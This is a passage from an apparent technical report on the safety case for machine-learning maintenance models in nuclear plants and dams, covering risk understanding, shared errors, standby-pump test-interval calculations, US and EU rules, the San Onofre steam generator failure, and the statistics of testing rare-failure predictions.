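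One of the report's examples of a use with minimal safety risk is a predictive maintenance model that prompts crews to service or replace parts early, to avoid unplanned downtime. Even then, the owner has to show that the model's failures won't interfere with safety functions. That is much easier to show for a model that adds maintenance work than for one that postpones work on a backup pump.

### Understanding a risk before accepting it

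In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026), of City St George's, University of London, raises an objection that concerns people more than failure rates. Bloomfield argues that anyone who accepts a risk should understand it well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility for it. This generalises one of ONR's safety principles, and Bloomfield sees a safety case as the way to demonstrate that understanding.

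Automation could let companies produce convincing documents faster while the people who sign them understand less. Bloomfield cites psychological research showing that people often think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A maintenance manager might read a clear report about a pump model and feel sure they understand the model, but be unable to say how changing the pump's lubricant would affect the model's forecasts.

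A description can give understanding without being complete or literally true. Bloomfield follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that simplified accounts can be "true enough" for a purpose. An engineer may treat a jagged crack in a pipe as a smooth ellipse and still reason correctly about how fast it will grow. But the engineer has to be able to use the simplified account to explain and predict, and has to tie it to evidence from the real pipe.

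Bloomfield proposes two documents to make this visible. An Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, someone involved in the decision explains what they understand and why that is enough, so others can challenge it.

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to inspect welds every six years instead of four because a crack-finding model performed well. The Understanding Basis would contain the detection trials, the crack-growth calculation, the simplifications in each and the remaining doubts. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the manager might explain why a missed crack would matter more with six years between inspections, which kinds of crack nobody tested, and what discovery would justify going back to four years. A manager who could write only that the model scored 95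 percent would not be ready to approve the change.

Bloomfield also suggests ways to test reviewers. An assessor could give them a plausible automated output that contains an error, or ask them to defend the decision without the tool. The work is preliminary, and trials of the two documents are still to come. It covers safety arguments in general, and its main example of automation is a tool that assembles safety cases.

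This objection doesn't rule out a model just because nobody can trace its inner workings, since nobody can trace a human inspector's either. A manager could understand the risk of using a model from good test results and knowledge of where it fails. To reject the model, a sceptic has to add that the available tests reveal too little, so the objection again depends on the second and third premises.

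Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby make that link in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that this isn't feasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some of them conventionally engineered.

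Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with efforts to assure the AI itself, but regard the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because some guards need AI too. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. Maintenance is often easier to guard, because a calendar can enforce a maximum inspection interval without recognising anything. Where such a guard exists, their reasoning supports using the model as an adviser rather than refusing to use it.

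### Weaker review

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is weakening nuclear regulation. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry. They object specifically to language models that draft licensing documents, so their argument applies to maintenance models only by extension.

Suppliers say these tools make licensing faster and cheaper. Guerra and Khlaaf say such claims are unsubstantiated and overlook what licensing is for. Engineers preparing a case work out whether the plant is safe, compare designs and explain their reasons. A tool that drafts the text doesn't do this for them. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that a tiny mistake can have cascading consequences. On similar grounds, the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for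 a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting.

Guerra and Khlaaf are also concerned about the regulator's independence and its safety margins. In February 2025 an executive order gave the White House budget office oversight of formerly independent agencies, including the NRC. An order in May required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, even if the design had no safety record. It also required the agency to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and with it the rule that doses must be as low as reasonably achievable.

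The first position depends on reviewers who will insist on protections that a supplier considers unnecessary. NRC staff wanted a maximum interval for calibrating pressure transmitters even though AMS argued that transmitters don't drift together. Reviewers with less time or independence might not have insisted on one. This is a reason to worry about how owners will use models, although it isn't evidence that the models perform badly.

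The sceptics' agreement should also count for a little less because some of them have worked together. Bloomfield co-wrote an earlier Adelard study of AI for ONR and has published with Guerra on safety arguments.

### Present practice fails too

The best reply to the sceptics is that the alternatives to a model are fallible too. Human inspectors miss flaws, and work done on a fixed schedule can cause harm. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling water couldn't reach the steam generators for the first eight minutes because two valves were shut. Workers had probably left them shut after a routine test, meant to keep the plant safe, two days earlier. Other failures did more to cause the partial meltdown.

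Unnecessary inspections also expose people to radiation. Suppose a plant's crews receive a combined dose of 0.1 sieverts a year from inspections that a good model would show to be unnecessary. Radiation protection specialists commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per sievert, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005 deaths a year. Guerra and Khlaaf defend the assumption behind this calculation, so they would have to count that harm against the present schedule.

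A calculation can be useful before anyone can fully validate it, as the history of nuclear regulation shows. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used uncertain data on equipment reliability and left out causes such as earthquakes and ageing. The agency distanced itself from the study in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island shortly afterwards was of a type that the study had ranked among the most probable.

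Sceptics can answer that the industry has at least bounded its inspectors' failures through qualification trials. But the bound is loose, and inspectors may do better in a trial, where they know an assessor is watching, than in ordinary inspections. If a 90 percent detection rate is acceptable for a person, a sceptic needs a reason to demand much more from a model doing the same job.

### What a fair comparison would need

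A fair trial would compare the whole inspection process with and without the model, because those are the owner's options. Inspectors and the model would examine the same welds without seeing each other's results. Engineers would cut open a sample of the welds, including some that both had passed, to find any cracks that both had missed. The owner would also need to record radiation doses and any faults introduced by maintenance, and continue the trial for several outages to see whether inspectors lost skill.

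Suppose a trial includes 200 cracked welds. The inspectors miss 20 (10 percent) and the model misses 16 (8 percent), with 8 cracks missed by both. Their results differ on only 20 cracks: the model alone finds 12 and the inspectors alone find 8. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time. So even 200 cracked welds, far more than a plant is likely to have, wouldn't show which was better.

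The same trial gives much stronger support for using an inspector and the model together, because combined they miss only 8 cracks, or 4 percent. Adelard suggests an arrangement of this kind, in which the model alerts a person when its result differs from theirs and the person makes the final decision. This should help most in monotonous work, where people make mistakes but software gives the same answer every time, provided that inspectors don't become less careful because of the model.

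Adelard expects AI to bring the greatest benefits where it does something that people and conventional software can't, such as predicting failures from very large data sets. These uses are also the hardest to validate, because there is no human performance to compare with and no other way to tell whether the output is right.

### New errors and shared errors

Sceptics also argue that an average miss rate leaves out how the errors arise. Operators know that inspectors get tired and can respond with shorter shifts or a second reader, but a model may miss an obvious crack for a reason nobody can identify. Adelard thinks unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that are rare in the training data, such as those produced when another component has failed, so the model could be least dependable when operators most need it.

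Shared errors are the more serious problem. Suppose a new type of crack appears at 20 plants. If inspectors at each plant have a 10 percent chance of missing it, and their errors are independent, at least one plant will almost certainly find the crack and warn the others. Suppose instead that all 20 plants use the same model, which has a 5 percent chance of being unable to recognise this type of crack and otherwise always finds it. On average the model misses half as many cracks as the inspectors, but when it misses this type, every plant misses it and nobody gets a warning.

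The industry relies heavily on that warning to stay safe. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra, who supports nuclear energy, attributes its safety partly to the time people spend learning from what goes wrong.

The example is too generous to human inspectors, because they share training, equipment and procedures. If a procedure specifies the wrong scanning angle, they may all miss the same crack. Developers can also make models differ, for example by training them on different parts of the data. But Adelard warns that this has unpredictable effects and may not help if the data or the requirements are wrong.

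The industry could keep some of its independence by continuing full human inspection at a few plants. If 2 of the 20 did so, the chance that nobody finds the new crack would fall from 5 percent to 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 2,000, again assuming independent errors. The other 18 plants would run with the crack until the warning reached them, so they would need enough margin to do so safely.

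## Whether a maintenance recommendation is itself safety-critical

A maintenance recommendation is safety-critical if a wrong one can cause an accident or disable the protection against one, even when the model making it doesn't operate any valves or pumps. The owner then needs evidence about the model or some other protection against its errors. An owner who believes that the model's mistakes can't cause an accident may adopt it much as they would adopt accounting software.

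The three positions first differ on whether a maintenance recommendation is itself safety-critical. People who would use models only as advisers consider the advice low-risk as long as fixed inspections and conventional alarms stay in place. People who would assure the model base its requirements on the harm a wrong output could cause. Strict sceptics would treat the advice as safety-critical from the start because they expect owners to relax the other protections over time.

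### From advice to harm

A maintenance recommendation most directly affects safety when it misses a defect. If a model clears a cracked weld and nobody looks at it again, that recommendation has removed the last chance to find the crack. Defects can become severe before anyone notices them. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid before workers found the damage in 2002.

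Deferring a test does harm more slowly. An emergency pump sits idle for most of its life and can fail without any sign, so a test is often the only way to discover the failure. An idle pump doesn't vibrate, so a model that advises on it has little data except the results of earlier tests.

Replacing a part by mistake swaps one with an operating record for one whose weaknesses nobody has seen yet. Work on healthy equipment can also introduce faults, and the equipment is out of service during the work. NRC staff (1997) reported that inspectors had found a substantial number of cases in which plants took equipment out of service for preventive maintenance without assessing the effect on safety, and that some of these cases had raised the risk significantly.

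Any of these errors can affect more than one machine. If a model recommends the wrong grease for one emergency pump, it will recommend the same grease for the pump beside it, and the plant can lose both. The same may happen at every plant that uses this model for the same pump. An owner can limit the damage by changing the grease in one pump first and running it for a while before changing the other.

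CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggested classifying AI tools by asking whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether anyone can check its output by other means. They had software faults in mind, but the same questions apply to faults in equipment such as pumps.

### Two standby pumps

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails while idle at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about once in 11 years. In a share β of failures, here 5 percent, a single cause disables both pumps. Crews test both pumps on the same day every month. Because the pumps have passed every test for years, a model recommends testing them every six months instead.

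For one pump, as for the pumped-storage station's level sensor, the average chance of being out of action is λτ ÷ 2, where τ is the time between tests. For the pair, it is approximately

((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers shared failures. The divisor in the first term is 3, not the 4 that squaring one pump's average would give, because the probability of having failed is highest for both pumps at the same point, just before the next test.

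| Average chance of being out of action | Tested monthly (730 hours) | Tested every six months (4,380 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Both pumps, separate failures | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |
| Both pumps, shared failures | 0.00018 | 0.0011 |
| Both pumps, total | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |

Each pump becomes six times as likely to be out of action, but the pair becomes more than eight times as likely, going from 2 in 10,000 to 17 in 10,000. This moves the pair from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band. The extra increase comes from the separate failures, because that term grows with the square of the interval and is now 36 times as large.

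The pumps' clean record is weak evidence for the change. At this failure rate, crews would find a failure only about once in six years, so there is a 60 percent chance of three years without one. If the true rate were twice as high, crews might not discover it for years.

The owner could recover some of the loss by testing the pumps three months apart and checking the other pump whenever one has failed. The owner would still test each pump every six months, but the figure for the pair would fall from 17 to about 9 in 10,000, which is still more than four times the original.

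Testing too often can also reduce safety, because a test can take a pump out of service. Suppose each test does so for four hours, which the table doesn't include. One pump's unavailability is then λτ ÷ 2 + 4 ÷ τ, which is lowest when τ is √(8 ÷ 10⁻⁵), or about 894 hours (37 days). A model that recommended weekly tests would leave the pump unavailable about 2.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 2.3 percent from testing every six months.

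### Adding work and removing it

In most cases, advice to add work still deserves more trust than advice to skip it, because doing the work is a way to check the advice. A crew that opens a pump knows it is out of service, can make sure the other pump is available, and can run the pump afterwards to catch many of the faults they might have introduced. If the owner skips the work, a failed pump goes unnoticed until the next test or until the plant needs it. Owners also have more financial reason to question advice that costs money than advice that saves it.

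An owner could sensibly let planners accept most extra inspections after a brief check, but require an engineering justification for each inspection removed. Extra work on standby safety equipment should also need a justification, because the four-hour outages increase the total time the equipment is unavailable.

Limited staff complicate this rule. If a crew has 40 hours left in an outage, all of them already scheduled, and the model adds a 10-hour job, another job has to wait. A model that only adds work can therefore still cause other work to be postponed, and nobody may have reviewed the postponed job.

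### The turbine that trips the reactor

Advice about maintaining a turbine may not belong in the least demanding region of the chart by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, even though a turbine makes electricity and usually has no part in shutting down the reactor. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data and decides whether the plant can cut some maintenance items. With less maintenance, the turbine has more unnecessary shutdowns. The reactor then has to shut down as well, and each shutdown is a demand on the reactor's protection system.

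As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose turbine faults shut down the reactor once every two years, and each time the plant needs at least one of its two standby pumps. If monthly testing keeps the probability that both pumps are out of action at 0.0002, the plant would have no working pump when it needs one 0.5 × 0.0002 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the turbine model's recommendations double the number of shutdowns, this rises to once in 5,000 years, even though the pumps are unchanged.

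Suppose the owner also follows another model's recommendation to test the pumps every six months. The rate becomes 1 × 0.0017 a year, or about once in 600 years, which is 17 times the original rate. A real plant would have other ways to cool the reactor, so this isn't the rate of accidents. But each recommendation may look modest to the department that approves it, and the increases multiply. To classify a model, engineers have to trace how its errors could affect the nearest safety function, even when it advises on equipment that has no safety function itself.

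### Which US rules would catch the change

The main US rules apply to the change an owner makes, whether an engineer or a model proposed it. They are sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cited in the form 10 CFR 50.65.

The NRC issued the maintenance rule, Section 50.65, in 1991 and put it into effect in 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* sums up its aim as "if it ain't broke, don't break it". The rule requires owners to monitor whether maintenance is working, but it didn't change how often plants had to do preventive maintenance. According to NRC (1997), it also covers some equipment outside the safety systems. This includes equipment whose failure could shut down the reactor, so the turbine would normally be in scope.

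Monitoring can be slow, and it catches a bad recommendation only after some harm is done. If the model's recommendations double turbine-related shutdowns from one every two years to one a year, the plant should expect two in a two-year review period. But it has a 41 percent chance of seeing one or none, which would look no worse than before.

In 1999 the NRC added a requirement, set out in *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, that owners "assess and manage the increase in risk" before carrying out maintenance. This requirement covers work such as opening one emergency pump while the other is already out of service. It doesn't apply when an owner decides to leave a pump alone, and advice to do that is usually harder to verify than advice to do maintenance.

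Other rules partly fill this gap. A plant's technical specifications, which are conditions of its licence, normally require tests of emergency pumps. The owner would need the NRC's approval to move from monthly to six-monthly tests, unless the plant has adopted an approved programme that lets the owner change test intervals. Regulatory Guide 1.177 explains how to justify such changes with risk calculations, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers risk-informed changes to the licence in general.

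The NRC uses Guide 1.174 to assess how much a change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. It treats an increase below one in a million as very small. It normally considers an increase of up to ten in a million if the plant's total is below 100 in a million, and normally rejects larger increases. The owner must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and monitor the results.

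The classification of the recommendation in the pump example depends on the plant's other cooling equipment as well as the pumps. With one shutdown every two years, the longer test interval adds about 0.0007 occasions a year when both pumps are needed but out of action. If the other equipment would fail on one in 1,000 of those occasions, the annual chance of core damage rises by 0.7 in a million, which counts as a very small change. If it would fail on one in 100, the increase is 7 in a million and the NRC would examine the change more closely.

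Under Guide 1.174, owners should also consider the cumulative effect of changes. This matters more when a model recommends the changes, because it can propose hundreds. Thirty changes that each add 0.5 in a million would each count as very small, but together they would add 15 in a million, which is above the limit.

Section 50.59 sets out when an owner can change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC first. The owner needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or would depart from an evaluation method described in the plant's safety analysis report. Replacing a crack-growth calculation in that report with a neural network would probably need approval, but cutting a maintenance task that isn't in the report might not.

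Section 50.69, set out in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), lets owners sort equipment by its significance for safety and relax some requirements where that significance is low. Safety equipment of low significance is then exempt from most of the maintenance rule's monitoring, though the owner must still have reasonable confidence that it will work. Advice to do less maintenance on this equipment therefore gets fewer checks. The sorting depends on failure rates, which can change when a model changes the maintenance.

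Since March 2026, developers of new reactors have been able to choose a newer set of rules, Part 53. Under *10 C.F.R. § 53.715*, owners must still assess risk before maintenance, and they must review their maintenance at least every 24 months. In that review they must balance preventing failures against the time equipment spends out of service, which is the trade-off in the 37-day calculation.

Existing plants remain under Part 50, which may also change. The 8 June 2026 version of Part 50, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, carries a notice of pending amendments. Patel's (2026) *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July.

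### The EU's test for a "safety component"

The EU instead classifies the AI system itself. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water and electricity.

The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

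The turbine model is hard to classify under this definition. Its supplier might sell it purely as a way to save money, which is a reason to apply the exclusion for efficiency tools. But its errors place more demands on the reactor's protection system, which is a reason not to exclude it. It is debatable whether an extra demand on a working protection system "endangers" anyone.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, before the amendment became law. Under the draft, a system performs a safety function if it detects a need for maintenance or inspection, such as worn parts, and skipping that work could directly lead to physical harm. But the Commission places a predictive-maintenance system for roads outside the high-risk class, because it is only one precaution among several and the road can operate safely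 without it.

The Commission would also consider any backup that could prevent the harm. A pump model might therefore be classed as high-risk at a plant that relies on it to decide when to test, but not at a plant that keeps its monthly tests. That fits the first position, since an owner who keeps independent protection faces fewer duties for the model. But the supplier has to classify the system by its intended purpose before selling it, and an owner may drop the monthly tests years later.

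Human review makes much less difference in the EU than in the three regulators' chart. The European Commission holds that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve each recommendation. An exemption covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the degree of human involvement can help show that a system does only those.

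The AI Act also leaves gaps for dams and nuclear plants. The Commission would apply the critical-infrastructure category only to operators that a member state has identified as critical. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive whose preamble excludes the nuclear parts of power plants, because other EU law covers them. A model for reactor cooling pumps might therefore fall outside the category. A model for a dam that only holds back floods might also fall outside it, because the category doesn't list flood control, although the failure of such a dam could kill more people than the failure of most listed infrastructure.

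Suppliers have until 2 December 2027 to meet the duties for critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 to meet those for AI in certain regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a critical-infrastructure system already on the market before the 2027 date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives August 2028 as the start date for the exclusion of efficiency tools. If that is correct, the exclusion would start eight months after the critical-infrastructure duties.

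Most of the technical standards that would show suppliers how to comply are unfinished. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management.

### San Onofre

A wrong prediction about replacement parts, made without machine learning, has already helped to close a nuclear plant. In 2004 Southern California Edison chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build new steam generators for Units 2 and 3 of its San Onofre plant. Mitsubishi used a computer code called FIT-III to predict how steam and water would flow around the thousands of tubes inside the generators.

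Unit 2 returned to power with its new steam generators in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011. A tube in Unit 3 leaked on 31 January 2012. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests.

According to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), modelling errors had left the design without enough margin against fluid-elastic instability, in which fluid flowing past a tube feeds energy into its vibration and makes it grow. The flow conditions near the top of the tubes were worse than predicted, and the supports didn't hold the tubes firmly enough.

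Edison audited its supplier, Mitsubishi, in 2004 and 2005. It found problems with Mitsubishi's control of the design and kept the company under extra oversight until May 2006. Another firm examined Unit 2's tubes in Japan and again in California, and found that shipping hadn't changed them. But examining unused tubes can't reveal a vibration that starts only when the reactor is at power. The NRC later inspected Mitsubishi and found that it hadn't adequately controlled how its design section and research centre worked together on the flow and vibration analyses.

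The error affected all four new steam generators, two in each unit. Unit 2 had less of this wear, possibly because of differences in manufacturing, but the NRC team concluded that it was susceptible to the same instability.

The plant's other protections worked. A radiation monitor detected the leak, operators shut down the reactor, and the estimated dose to a member of the public was less than a millionth of the yearly limit. The greater danger was that another accident, such as a break in a main steam line, might have burst the weakened tubes. NRC (2013) made a preliminary finding of low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3, assuming the danger had lasted 172 days.

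According to the NRC Inspector General, Edison had made the replacement under section 50.59. The NRC's inspection team judged that Edison had reviewed the major design changes appropriately under that section, though the team wanted to look further at a change in the stress analysis method. An owner can therefore follow the rules for classifying a change and still install equipment based on a wrong prediction.

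After the leak, engineers traced the trouble to errors in a conventional code, and Edison's staff revised it. Finding and correcting such errors would be harder in a trained model. The revision came too late for the steam generators, and neither unit ran again. In June 2013 Edison announced that it would retire both.

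## How much testing a rare-failure prediction would need

Southern California Edison did not learn that its supplier's prediction was wrong until a tube leaked. To find out in advance how often a model's predictions are wrong, an owner has to test them on cases with known outcomes, and rare failures provide very few of those. The owner can work out how many cases are needed using basic probability.

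### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on any one demand with probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers run n trials and see no failures, they can ask how bad the system could still be. By convention they take the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

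(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. After 30,000, they can claim it is below about 1 in 10,000. The 29-crack test uses the same calculation with p set at 0.1. Raising the confidence to 99 percent changes the 3 to 4.6, which gives ONR's figure of 46,000 tests. With one failure in the trials, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to support 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence.

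As in the 29-crack test, the 95 percent means that a system that isn't good enough would fail at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

The trials also have to be independent of each other and representative, meaning that each kind of case appears in the same proportion in the test as in service. A test of thirty thousand easy cases would not show whether the system can handle hard ones.

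Only defective components can test a model's miss rate. If an industry has 1,000 similar pumps and each develops a serious bearing defect once every 20 years, the industry has 50 defects a year. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1 in 100 defects would take six years of data from the whole industry, and showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 600 years.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

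Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for software in aircraft and other critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. The usual target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving the program a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion.

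Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, it took nearly twelve times as much testing in total to raise the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program's reliability less.

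In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated test times for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives an input only once a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need just 16 days of testing. A pump model might well give advice once a month and process a stored record in less than a second. But testers also have to know whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program, as Butler and Finelli point out. For a pump model, the right answer depends on whether the pump went on to fail, and a million stored records that an owner can run overnight might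 include only a dozen failures.

An owner who uses two models that each miss 1 defect in 100 would still need a large test to show that the pair rarely fails. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same defect only once in 10,000, but checking that directly would take about 30,000 defects. Past experience gives little reason to assume independence. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A tight crack in a noisy weld could be such an input for two crack-finding models.

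According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli thought the only options were to lower the requirement to a testable level or to give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable, as an owner does by keeping a fixed inspection interval.

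### Counting what the owner already knows

The 3 ÷ n rule uses only the test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how the developers built the model and how similar models have performed. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

With few or no failures in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to justify much less. The assessor might state only one belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least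 support to the claim being assessed.

Call the stated confidence θ, the stated rate ε and the rate the owner wants to claim p, where p is higher than ε. After a clean test, the most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, because that is where a good system is least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the rest just above p, because that is where a bad system is most likely to pass. Bayes' theorem then gives the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below p:

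θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a model's miss rate. It shows how many defects in a row the model must catch before the assessor can be 95 percent confident in the claim. In each case ε is a tenth of the claimed rate.

| Assessor's starting confidence in ε | To claim fewer than 1 miss in 100 | To claim fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 83 | 8,300 |
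| 50 percent | 326 | 32,700 |
| 10 percent | 569 | 57,100 |
| None stated (3 ÷ n rule) | 299 | 30,000 |

Depending on how well supported it is, a prior can cut the testing needed by nearly three quarters or nearly double it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. With the ordinary method, showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a death. The figure falls to 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident.

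With this method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim better than ε. It also penalizes failures heavily. In another of the paper's examples, which allows for one death, the ordinary method needs 243 million miles and the conservative one needs 3.9 billion, even with the strong prior.

A convenient prior can understate how much testing is needed without anyone noticing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the conservative method with a common choice of prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each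 range. The number of demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000. Most of the apparent evidence of reliability had come from the detailed shape of the prior, which nobody had justified.

So the method is worth using only if the owner has good grounds for θ. Salako and Muhammad list successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. Code analysis offers little for a trained model. A developer's record could help, but only if it is long. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A developer would therefore need eight successes out of eight to justify a probability of 90 percent. If success means missing fewer than 1 defect in 1,000, somebody would have had to test each of those eight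 models on about 3,000 defects.

An owner can also start with a more limited claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new airliner. Test flights can't support a claim about the whole life of the fleet, but they may support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. If those six months pass without failure, they support a claim about a longer period. An owner could likewise approve a model for one outage and a limited set of pumps, and extend the approval as the evidence grows. This works only if the owner would find out when the model was wrong.

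### One correct alarm in a hundred

In addition to any failures it misses, a model that predicts rare failures produces many false alarms, even if its false-alarm rate is low.

Suppose that one dam in 10,000 fails each year. This is a round figure for illustration, and the true rate differs between kinds of dam. Earth and rock dams are at significantly higher risk of breaching than other types, according to *Bayesian Network-Based Earth-Rock Dam Breach Probability Analysis Integrating Machine Learning* (2025). Suppose also that a warning model catches 99 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of sound dams each year. Over a million dam-years (one dam observed for one year is one dam-year), the results would be:

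| | Dam fails | Dam doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 percent. That share would rise to about 9 percent if dams failed ten times as often, and fall to about 0.1 percent if they failed a tenth as often.

Such a model could still be useful, though the right response to an alarm depends on what it costs to check the dam. A dam with an alarm is nearly 100 times as likely to fail as an average dam, which is a good reason to send an engineer to look at it. The alarm alone doesn't justify draining the reservoir, because the owner would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

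The absence of an alarm is harder to rely on. According to the table, a dam with no alarm has about one chance in a million of failing that year. But that figure depends on the model catching 99 percent of failures, which an owner has almost no way of showing. If the model has caught all ten failures on record, its detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent (the tenth root of 0.05) at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a dam with no alarm would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of failing that year, which is 26 times as high. Supporting the 99 percent rate at the same confidence level would take 299 failures, all caught.

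### Which score to ask for

Suppliers often report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. The model in the table is right 99 percent of the time. An owner who compared only accuracy would instead choose a program that never raises an alarm, because it is wrong only about the 100 dams that fail and so is right 99.99 percent of the time.

Recall, also called sensitivity or the detection rate, is the share of real failures that the model catches, here 99 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 1 percent. An owner needs both figures, with precision calculated for a fleet that has a realistic number of failures.

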